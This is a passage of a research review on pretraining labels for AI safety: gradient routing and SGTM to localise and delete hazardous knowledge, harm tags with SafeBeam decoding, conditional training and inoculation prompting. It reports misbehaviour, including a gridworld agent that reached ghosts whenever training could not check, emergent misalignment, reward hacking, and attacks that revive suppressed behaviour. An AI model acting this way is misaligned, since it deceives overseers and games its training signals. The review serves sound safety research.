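Text did not help models that were already pretrained, and sometimes harmed them, whereas AligNet improved such models. The two methods differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but AligNet's penalty for changing the weights may have preserved what its student models had learned in pretraining.

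TextTeacher is further from human judgement than AligNet is, because machines wrote its captions. It measures accuracy but not whether the models group things more like people do.

### A bias in learning

These methods changed how models generalise but did not give them goals. After AligNet, a model given one lizard labelled "animal" is more likely to apply the label to a fish than to a lime. This does not affect whether a system using the model would protect animals, harm them or ignore them. In the board game, the agent's goal came entirely from the rewards for red tiles, and the descriptions affected where it searched for them.

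Such a bias could still matter for values, because developers always teach them through a limited number of examples. If an assistant learns in post-training to refuse to help someone gas a neighbour with bleach and ammonia, it might extend the refusal to other poisons if it groups requests by purpose, or to questions about cleaning a bathroom if it groups them by wording. Human-like groupings would make the first outcome more likely, but none of these experiments tested this.

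They also don't show that the bias would last. Zhang and colleagues' language models gained a more human-like sense of similarity from synonyms, but later training overrode it. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have the same weakness with broad relationships as image models, and suggest that similar methods could help.

### Human errors and disagreements

One objection to training on human judgements is that they contain mistakes and prejudices, and that they differ between groups of people. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept this. They say that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, and leave it to future work to find out how a model could learn from human knowledge without copying human flaws.

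Their method partly accounts for disagreement. The teacher learns estimated probabilities instead of a single right answer, so if people are evenly split over a triplet, the target is evenly split too. But an even split could mean that everyone was unsure, or that two cultures each had a definite and opposite view. The target is the same in both cases, and in the second, a model trained on it might match neither culture's judgements.

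People's answers also depend on what they are thinking about. Someone planning dinner might put the fish with the lime and leave out the lizard. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the lack of context among their method's limitations. This limitation would be serious for judgements about harm, since bleach belongs with soap on a shopping list but with ammonia in a safety warning.

Nauen and colleagues warn that a captioning model may have learned gender, racial or cultural biases from the web, and that these could pass through the captions into the image model. They advise developers to inspect the captions and to test the finished model on different groups of people. They also warn that such biases may be hard to detect. Examining the finished model reveals little about them, because the part that predicted the text is no longer there.

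## Using labels to choose where in a network a concept is stored

Similarity judgements change which things a network treats as alike, but they don't determine which weights store that knowledge. A developer who wants to inspect or delete a concept needs to know which weights store it, and searching a trained model may find only some of them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposed choosing these weights before training, by using each document's label to restrict which weights the document can change.

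### Two blocks and two kinds of text

A tiny example network adds the outputs of two blocks, one general and one removable. It trains on ordinary text and on text about making poisons, and each block has a separate weight for each kind of text. For a poison document, the network outputs a + b, where a is the general block's weight and b is the removable block's. The correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)².

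The gradient is −(1 − a − b) for both weights. If η is the size of the training step, the masked updates are

a ← a + η·r_a·(1 − a − b)

b ← b + η·r_b·(1 − a − b).

In standard training, both masks, r_a and r_b, are 1. If the concept's two weights start at zero, they grow together until each reaches 0.5. The same happens to the two weights for ordinary text, so deleting the removable block would remove half of what the network has learned about ordinary text as well as half of what it has learned about the concept.

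Gradient routing sets the masks r_a to 0 and r_b to 1 for poison documents, and the reverse for ordinary documents. With η = 0.5, the first poison document raises b to 0.5, the second raises it to 0.75, and b then approaches 1 while a stays at 0. Deleting the removable block now reduces the output for poison documents from 1 to 0 and leaves ordinary text unaffected.

In a deep network, the gradient reaches the early layers by passing back through the later ones, and Cloud and colleagues put their masks along the way. If g(v) is the routed gradient at a point v in the network, and v feeds into later points u, then

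g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v, summed over those later points.

Setting every α to 1 gives standard training, and setting one to 0 blocks that path for that example. The masks don't affect the prediction, so the whole network is still used to predict a document even when only part of the network can learn from it.

### California, forests and viruses

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web pages. Wherever the next word was "California", they let the gradient in most layers pass through only one number in the hidden state. After training, the word most closely tied to that number was "California", followed by words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had restricted the gradient only for "California". Adding a constant to this number made the model write about California.

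Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland. The researchers added neurons to the model, routed selected words from those stories to these neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When every forest story had a label, filtering the stories out before training made the removal hardest to undo by retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did. But the more text they routed, the worse the model became at predicting other stories.

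In their largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web pages, so at first the deletion did more harm to general ability. They repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary pages, then let it relearn from two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web pages. The difference was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than those words. However, retraining on two texts is only a mild test of whether someone could restore the knowledge.

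### Absorption

The main argument for routing dangerous text instead of discarding it, which would be simpler, is that labels are usually incomplete. Routing some of the documents on a topic also leads the network to store more of what it learns from the unlabelled ones in the assigned part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They suggest that routing creates features in that part that are useful for the whole topic, and that these features then help to predict unlabelled documents, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

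The invented network shows a simple version of this. Suppose half the poison documents have no label and update both weights. The removable weight b then learns from every poison document and the general weight a from only half of them, so b grows twice as fast. When the weights add up to 1, b is ⅔ and a is ⅓, so deleting b leaves a third of the knowledge. A filter would discard the labelled half, but the network would learn from the other half until its output was 1, so filtering would remove none of the knowledge.

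Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption with an improved method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It applies masks to the gradients of the weights themselves instead of along the path, so a blocked weight no longer cuts off the learning signal to earlier layers. SGTM treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | Prediction uses | Weights that learn |
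|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | Whole network | Removable part |
| Confidently labelled as other text | Network without the removable part | The rest |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The second group teaches the model to work without the removable part, which the developer sets to zero after training.

Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, the removable part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label, the model still knew as much Spanish after the removal as a standard model would learn from about one million tokens, so less than 1% of the information in the unlabeled text had leaked into the rest of the network. If they had filtered out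 the labeled Spanish text instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues also looked at the gradients from Spanish text with the masks switched off. Relative to their size, the weights in the removable part received much larger updates than the other weights did, which is direct evidence of absorption.

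When the classifier instead labelled English text as Spanish, the SGTM model was worse at English than the filtered model at most error rates, although the gap narrowed as the error rate rose.

Spanish is an unusually easy topic to separate, since most of its words don't occur in English. The missing labels were also chosen at random. A real classifier for dangerous chemistry would tend to miss the documents that look least like its other examples, such as a recipe in slang or a forum post that never names the poison. The removable part might also be least likely to absorb those documents. Nobody has yet tested this properly. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also removed labels at random in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the largest study of the approach.

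### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Real classifiers make many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite one for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Using it as a filter would discard over 8% of the training data. To test SGTM with imperfect labels, they trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. An existing classifier had sorted the articles by topic. One filter discarded the biology articles, and a stricter one also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

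The table gives each model's compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means a standard model could reach the same loss with 38% less computation. Ideally the penalty would be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Subject | Biology filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

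The filtered models have negative penalties in the last row because they spent the computation saved on biology on more articles about other subjects. (The paper also gives SGTM's 5% as 6%.)

SGTM removed the most biology, and Shilov and colleagues show that its loss on biology was higher than the filtered models' at any given level of general ability. But it isn't clearly the best method. Compared with the simple filter, SGTM raised the penalty on biology by four points and the penalty on medicine and neighbouring subjects by 31. A developer who wants a model useful to doctors might reasonably choose the filter. SGTM is more attractive if the last few per cent of the knowledge is the dangerous part. That is plausible for weapons, but a test on Wikipedia can't establish it.

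The removal was fairly hard to reverse. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, those trained with SGTM or the strict filter needed 92 million tokens to match a standard model, and the one trained with the simple filter needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, a common method for making a trained model forget, needed only 13 million.

SGTM also improved greatly on the original form of gradient routing. On the same task, the original form finished training with about the same losses that the simple filter had reached a fifth of the way through.

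Filtering has improved too. *Beyond Data Filtering* labelled whole articles, but a program can also label each token and remove only the relevant passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, for models with 1.8 billion parameters, this made learning medicine take 7,000 times as much computation. The slowdown grew with model size. Accurate token labels would make absorption less necessary.

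### Modules that can stay or go

Unlike filtering, localisation can produce a model with the knowledge and a model without it from the same training run. A developer could give a vetted laboratory the version with knowledge of virology and everyone else the version without it. SGTM did this poorly in its standard form. Even before deletion, its Wikipedia model had a penalty of 85% on biology, because so few weights had been free to learn it. Looser masks cut this to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was 88%, slightly below the penalty from filtering.

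Roland and colleagues designed GRAM for this purpose. It adds a small module for each sensitive topic to every layer. For example, training on text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. During training on ordinary text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the shared weights learn to work with or without a module.

The experiments used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, a single GRAM model performed about as well in each of five configurations as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training computation. LoRA, a simpler method that trains a filtered model and then trains a small add-on for each topic, did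 the same.

The methods differed when half of all the training text had no label. After the developers removed a topic, the GRAM model could still predict text about it as well as a standard model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering and LoRA. This is good evidence for absorption on realistic text, but the GRAM model still kept much of its ability to predict text about the removed topic.

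GRAM worked about as well as filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, larger models fell further behind a standard model of the same size on the removed topic. But standard models also improve with size, and Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed topics in absolute terms than the smaller ones. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, has not used GRAM in its production models.

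### Fixing the direction of a concept

Gradient routing restricts which weights training can update. Another approach lets training update all the weights, but adds a loss that pulls a concept towards a chosen direction in the hidden state. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) fixed this direction before training. Steerling-8B also has a direction for every labelled concept, but the direction is learned during training.

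They used a very small network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. The numbers form a vector z of length 1. To anchor red to the first number, they chose v = (1, 0, 0, 0) and added the loss

L_anchor = 1 − z·v

for colours with the label "red". If the first number of z is 0.2, the loss is 0.8, and it falls to zero when z points exactly along v. Another loss applies to all colours and pushes apart any two whose vectors are nearly the same. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the red label, and the researchers assigned those labels with some randomness to imitate imperfect data.

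This was enough to make red easy to suppress. Subtracting the part of z that pointed along v raised the error for red from 0 to 0.28, slightly more than the error from drawing grey instead, and left lime, purple and cyan unchanged. Permanently deleting the weights for the first number worked less well because it also ruined cyan, which is the opposite of red and lay at the other end of the same axis.

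Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this by adding losses that kept other colours off the axis. The losses were strong early in training, when they pushed even red away, and weaker later, when the anchor drew red back. Deletion then raised the error for red to 0.34 and did not affect cyan. These results come from the most selective models among the best of 60 runs. Across all the runs, the selectivity of deletion varied considerably.

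A follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, considers whether anchoring would encourage a model to hide a concept, the worry that critics raised about Steerling-8B. It argues that this is unlikely because anchoring penalises the model only for putting the concept in the wrong place, not for representing it. This seems right for a simple anchor but is less clear for the version with a reserved axis, where the early losses do push red away and could lead the network to store it elsewhere. That evidently didn't happen in the chosen colour model, since deletion removed red almost completely.

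No one has yet tried the method on a language model. Colours are a favourable case, since red has an exact definition and similar colours have similar numbers. The post also suggests that a transformer could get around an anchored concept by attending to the earlier words that expressed it.

### When the labels stop

Routing and anchoring enforce a concept's location throughout training. A small experiment tested how much of a learned structure survives without enforcement, using Domineering, a board game in which players take turns placing vertical and horizontal dominoes. A researcher trained a small network to play on a 16 × 16 board and to predict how many more vertical than horizontal moves were available in each of 16 sectors. The researcher then used this network as the first three layers of a larger one. The new parts of those layers started with output weights of zero, so they had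 no effect at first. The researcher trained the larger network only on the game.

At the end of training, a probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in the sector counts, compared with 28% in a large network started from random weights. A larger network built from a small one without the extra task scored below both, so the difference came from the labels and not simply from the head start. But the gap shrank throughout training, and different ways of extrapolating the curve gave conflicting answers about whether it would disappear. There were only three runs of each kind, and no test of whether the network used the sector counts when it played.

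The result gives little reason to expect a hidden state to stay organised by itself. Physically separate modules should be more robust, since deleting one removes whatever it contains, but later training could still teach the shared weights the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues list the effect of post-training on their modules as an open question.

### Storing a concept and acting on it

Knowing where a concept is stored lets a developer remove, strengthen or monitor it. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring a module's activity to detect when a model is using dangerous knowledge. Localizing a concept doesn't make learning more efficient, and SGTM made it slightly less so.

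Choosing where a concept is stored also doesn't determine what the model does with it, because training still optimises the model to predict the next word, whichever weights it updates. A module that held everything the model knew about honesty would help it write a convincing lie as well as recognise one.

Removing knowledge can prevent some harmful acts by leaving the model unable to do them. A model without the relevant chemistry can't tell someone how much chloramine gas would fill a neighbour's flat, however cleverly they ask. But the model may still be just as likely to try to help, and if the person pastes a chemistry text into the prompt, it can use that text. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with filtering.

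In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues changed what an agent pursued. The agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid and was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In most episodes, the training program couldn't identify which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could observe when this was the case. Ordinary training penalized the agent only for reaching ghosts that the program could identify. The agent learned to avoid the ghost in those episodes and to go to a nearby ghost in the others.

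With gradient routing, each labelled episode updated only the module for the square the agent had reached. After training, using only the diamond module made the agent head for diamonds, even when nobody could check. With labels for 5% of squares, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels.

This worked because the labels described the agent's own behavior and each module stored a way of acting, whereas labels on pretraining text describe what other people wrote. Cloud and colleagues also note that the agent had to behave sensibly with a module missing, which was easy on a grid with two goals. A language model's tendency to deceive, however, may depend mostly on parts of the network that also support abilities people want to keep, such as understanding what someone else believes.

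## Preference and harm tags in pretraining text

A label can also express a value judgement, such as "good" or "harmful". Developers who use such labels hope that a model that learns to judge other people's text will also write better text.

### Five ways to use a score

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They had three separate aims for the models: to avoid insults and threats, to avoid revealing personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the official style guide. A program they call a reward model scored every sentence or line of code. It was a small toxicity classifier for insults and a style checker for code. They call the approach pretraining with human feedback, although nobody rated the training text by hand.

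They compared ordinary training with five ways of using the scores.

| Objective | Treatment of a sentence with a bad score |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Discard the whole document if its average score is too low |
| Conditional training | Put a "bad" token before the sentence and train on it as usual |
| Unlikelihood | Train the model to give the sentence's words a low probability |
| Reward-weighted regression | Give the sentence less weight in the loss |
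| Advantage-weighted regression | Give it less weight if it scores worse than the model predicted |

In conditional training, every other sentence gets a "good" token, except for a random 1% that get no token at all. If sᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ its token, the loss is

L = −log P(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …).

Unlike the headers in MeCo, the tokens count towards the loss, so the model also learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad. To generate text, the developer starts with the good token and sets the probability of the bad token to zero.

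Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off. On a toxicity classifier's scale from 0 to 1, samples from the ordinary model averaged 0.0141 and samples from the conditionally trained model averaged 0.0011. Filtering also worked well and beat conditional training on code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. Korbak and colleagues measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's.

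The two weighting methods achieved little. In reward-weighted regression, the weight is exp(R/β), where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. With β = 1, the setting for this task, a sentence that is 90% likely to be toxic has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a harmless one, so the model still learns to write insults, only a little more slowly.

On other tests, the conditionally trained models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, and did about as well on a set of language tasks after further training on each task. They were worse at writing Python programs that worked.

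### One sentence under two tags

Take the opening "My neighbour is a complete". Suppose that 60% of the training sentences that begin this way have the good token and 40% have the bad one. In the good sentences the next word is "idiot" 1% of the time, and in the bad ones it is "idiot" 60% of the time. An ordinary model learns only the mixture:

P(idiot) = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.246.

A conditionally trained model learns the two parts separately. After the good token, it gives "idiot" a probability of 0.01, making the insult about 25 times less likely, but it would still write "idiot" 60% of the time after the bad token.

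The shares of 0.6 and 0.4 also depend on the text that comes before. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design* that whoever writes the prompt can therefore shift them. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can lead an ordinary model to continue the text as a Reddit thread. Supplying the tag fixes the shares at 1 and 0, whatever the prompt.

The prompt can still influence which "good" sentence comes next. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would provoke insults. After ten rounds, the average toxicity of answers to the worst prompt was 0.96 for the ordinary model and 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. The difference is large, but the attacks were still getting stronger when the search ended.

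All of this depends on the developer setting the token. If the model chose its own tokens, the 0.6 and 0.4 would return to the calculation, and the model would write insults about as often as they appear in the training text.

### Feedback from the start or at the end

Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the scores only for the remainder. For personal information, conditional training gave a final score of 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when introduced halfway, and 0.0023 when introduced at 90%. The model trained conditionally from the start took ten rounds of attack to leak as much personal information as the model that started at 90% did after one.

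Korbak and colleagues conclude that teaching good behaviour from the start is better than teaching bad behaviour and then trying to undo it. However, the models that started later also processed far fewer tagged sentences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of seeing more tagged text. The comparison also left out modern preference training. They tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores, but excluded it because the results weren't competitive. None of the models were trained to be assistants, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would remain after post-training.

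In 2023, Google used control tokens on a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, with good results for toxicity, according to Korbak and colleagues.

### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined a harm tag with several other measures in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They first scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and two cheaper models then scored the rest. They kept the higher of the two scores, to miss as little harmful text as possible. One of these two models had seven billion parameters. If it read all 600 billion training tokens, its scoring alone took about 1.4 times as much computation as the training.

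The treatment of a document depended on its score:

- **Scores 1 to 3.** A language model rewrote the document with an explanation of what was sensitive about it. A web page offering a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
- **Scores 4 and 5.** The language model turned the document into a dialogue in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. It then turned the dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson.

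The tag was a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted it into harmful text at random positions, amounting to 5% of the length, and never into safe text. An ideal model would therefore learn that

P(tag comes next) = 0.05 × P(this text is harmful, given the words so far).

Suppose a model has written "Bleach and ammonia give off chloramine gas". If it continues with "so store them apart", the text is perhaps 2% likely to be harmful, and the model gives the harm tag a probability of 0.001. If it continues with "which is how to get rid of him", those figures might rise to 90% and 0.045. The tag's probability can therefore serve as a harm detector, even if the model never outputs the tag.

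The decoding method SafeBeam uses this detector. It keeps several candidate continuations and extends each by one token. It then computes the probability that the tag comes next in each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Because SafeBeam ranks the candidates instead of applying a limit to the probability, it discards half of them whether all or none are harmful.

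### What the tag added

After ordinary instruction tuning that included safety examples, all the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared when Maini and colleagues trained them further on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but is known to weaken refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded.

| Pretraining | Successful harmful requests |
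|---|---|
| All the text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Also refusals | 25.1% |
| Also moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Also the warning tag | about 8% |
| Unchanged text, with the tag only in instruction tuning | about 30% |

Removing all harmful text made the model slightly less safe, perhaps because it had never learned what a harmful request looks like. The rewritten documents, refusals and lessons lowered the rate to 20% and hardly changed the average on nine tests of general ability (42.9, versus 42.8 for unchanged text).

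The tag then more than halved the remaining rate. But the 8% figure probably includes the effect of SafeBeam, a search procedure that avoids the tag. If so, part of the gain came from SafeBeam, and the model might answer more of the requests without it. Maini and colleagues always used the tag together with the other measures, so the effect of the tag alone is unknown.

They take the last row of the table as proof that the tag must be present during pretraining. The comparison seems unfair, because the model with the late tag had standard pretraining, without the rewritten documents, refusals or lessons. Those measures alone had lowered the rate to 20%, so timing can account for only part of the difference between 30% and 8%.

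### When to start

Members of the same team trained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens for *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). One model had the safety measures from the start. Two began with only safe text, and the measures were added after 20% of training for one and 60% for the other. The fourth had only safe text throughout. The researchers generated answers with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam.

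| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with optimised attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning basic language and facts before the safety measures begin, but that SafeBeam needs the model to have practised the tag's meaning for as long as possible. The last row doesn't fit their explanation for SafeBeam. The differences between start times could also be due to chance, because the error bars measure variation between samples from the same model, and there appears to have been only one pretraining run for each start time.

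As in Korbak and colleagues' work, models that started earlier also got more of the special data, but Sam and colleagues report that more of it did not consistently make a model safer. An early start didn't harm general ability. The model with the measures from the beginning had the highest average, 37.2 compared with 36.1 for the one trained only on safe text, though most of that difference came from a single trivia test. With SafeBeam, an early start made models refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

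Sam and colleagues then trained probes on the models' hidden states to tell safe web text from harmful. Starting earlier made the two kinds of text easier to separate. The effect was slight without tags and much clearer with them, and the model with tags from the beginning had the cleanest separation.

### Recognising harm and avoiding it

The central objection to harm tags, which also applies to source tags, is that once a model has learned to recognise harmful text, it can also write it on request, so whoever sets the tag chooses the behaviour. Anyone who could run Korbak and colleagues' model could start it with the bad token. Anyone who could modify SafeBeam could have it keep the half of the candidates most likely to be harmful, and this would work better if the model had learned the tag well.

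Some researchers want this kind of switch. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) describes tokens that switch one model between distinct safety behaviours. Castillo and colleagues replaced the good and bad tokens with 844 features from a sparse autoencoder, and fed them to the model through a separate channel that the text can't alter. Their three-billion-parameter model resisted prompts designed to counteract the steering. They say they want a structure that doesn't commit the developer to any set of values. Such a control is useful against hostile prompts, but it works equally well for anyone who operates it, whatever their aims.

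The timing study gives the objection some support. With ordinary sampling, the model that most clearly separated safe from harmful text gave more harmful answers than the models that started at 20% or 60%, which suggests that recognising harm is not enough. That model was usually the safest with SafeBeam, which uses the tag's probability.

One argument for tagging is that it changes the model's default behaviour. In ordinary training, every insult in the data makes the model slightly more likely to produce insults in any context. If a tag marks the insults, the model can learn to associate them with the tag and is less likely to produce them without it. On this view, the model can learn from harmful text without learning to imitate it by default.

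Neither of the two main experiments tests this reply well. Korbak and colleagues always supplied the good token, so they never measured the default. Maini and colleagues put tags at random positions, so a harmful passage runs for about 20 tokens on average before its first tag. Until then it looks like ordinary text, and the model still learns to begin such passages without a tag.

### Inoculation prompting

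The best evidence for the reply comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with the answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally picks up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals.

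They suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish more predictable. If it raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 90%, the loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 0.11. Training then has little loss left to reduce by changing the model's general habits.

The same method also works against more harmful behavior. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code often become hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples almost eliminated this effect in three datasets. A second team had been testing the same idea, and its paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the method reduced flattery, toxic text and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

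A bad token in pretraining is much like an inoculation prompt applied to the whole web. One difference is that the wording of an inoculation prompt matters, as Tan and colleagues found that neither a meaningless string nor a harmless sentence about writing code had any effect. Random strings did work in MeCo, where the model had most of pretraining to learn what they stood for. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that a prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned the fact.

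However, the separation is far from complete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. In a test that used the format of those answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" did so at most 1% of the time when tested without it. When tested with the prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led the models to give their name as Hitler at substantial rates.

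Dubiński and colleagues found less of this when a model trained on answers it had written itself. In an experiment with deliberate lies, such a model gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt and never under milder variants. A model trained on another model's answers gave them 22% of the time under the exact prompt. The difference matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models, where the model probably also learns from its own answers. In pretraining, by contrast, the model wrote none of the text it learns from.

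The prompts that will bring back a suppressed behaviour are hard to list in advance, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial way to find them. The prompts that revived a behaviour most strongly also produced hidden states closer to those from the original training prompt.

### A token for quarantine

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to give a new token a meaning before fine-tuning. They continued pretraining a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of invented documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. According to the documents, AI systems may misbehave in a "quarantine" context but behave normally outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give reckless medical, financial and sporting advice with the quarantine token in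 the prompt, and tested it without the token.

Adding the special documents reduced the model's rate of reckless advice from 49% to 21%, and its rate of misbehaviour in other tests from 41% to 17%. Harmless habits from the same training data, such as answering in German, still carried over. So a label from late pretraining can affect how a model generalises from later training, which is the strongest evidence so far for the reply.

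The boundary was weak, though. When the prompt contained the ordinary word "quarantine" instead of the token, the rates rose to 51% and 37%, about the same as with no special documents. The words "simulation" and "sandbox" also raised them. The method did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. A plain inoculation prompt during fine-tuning did better on reckless advice and about equally well on the other tests.

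The token may not account for all of the reduction in misbehaviour. Documents in which the AI merely relates everything to baking while in quarantine also reduced it, but by less. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI can also affect behaviour without any tag.

### Turning a verdict into an action

Another answer to the objection is to train the model to act when it recognises harm. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a small classifier to label each stretch of about a hundred words in the pretraining text "Safe" or "Unsafe", and inserted the label directly after the stretch. They put an end-of-text marker after each "Unsafe". The model therefore learned to check what it had just written and to stop if the label was "Unsafe". They used the same format for instruction tuning.

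They tested the method in an invented medical world where they controlled every fact. Stating that drug B leads to heart failure is acceptable there, since a patient may need to know. Answering which drug causes heart failure counts as harmful, because the person asking may want to hurt someone, even though the answer contains the same fact in the opposite direction. They trained small models on each version of the data, then attacked them in two ways, by supplying the first word of the model's answer and by fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

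| Pretraining data | Success of the first attack | Success of the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harmful statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Models trained on data with no harmful statements could still infer the harmful answers from the safe ones. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome stopped nearly all attacks but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. When the training data included verdicts, accuracy on safe questions was 75%.

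A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text with verdicts also resisted attacks better than an ordinary model and the one from Maini and colleagues. Part of that gain may come from the verdicts in its instruction tuning, which the other models lacked. Still, the method removes one weakness of a good or bad token, since the model produces the verdict itself instead of relying on a user to set it. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can't control how the model generates text, but someone with a copy of the weights could do so, for example by blocking the word "Unsafe".

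Preference and harm tags in pretraining text judge sentences that other people wrote. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), however, describes a method in which a judge model compares continuations written by the model being trained during continued pretraining. These labels describe the model's own behaviour, as they did for Cloud and colleagues' gridworld agent, so pretraining starts to resemble preference training.

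### Innate signals as labels

A different argument for value labels draws on how the brain learns. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger one, which includes the cortex, learns nearly everything from experience. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that evolution has largely fixed. These circuits can make a child flinch when something scuttles towards its hand, even though they don't understand the word "spider". Each flinch acts as a label that trains predictors in the learning part. Eventually a picture or thought of a spider is enough to activate these predictors, and the child avoids places where it expects spiders, such as the cellar.

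The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, had made the related proposal in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain trains different areas on different objectives, and that simple innate objectives help more complex learning get started. Marblestone later drew on Byrnes's account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

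If this account is right, a label can be much cruder than the value it teaches. A few innate reactions, repeated throughout childhood, would attach feelings to concepts that evolution could not have built in. By analogy, labels from a mediocre harm classifier might teach a model a much better concept of harm than the classifier's own.

The analogy is weakest on whether labels affect action, which is also where the objection to harm tags is strongest. In Byrnes's account, the predictors help decide which plans a person pursues, so the labels affect action directly. In pretraining, a tag is one more token to predict, and it affects what the model writes only if something like SafeBeam or a stop marker connects the tag to the output. Innate signals also respond to the child's own situation, often to the results of its own actions, and they continue for life. Reinforcement learning on a model's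 own answers seems a closer match to these signals than tags on web pages.

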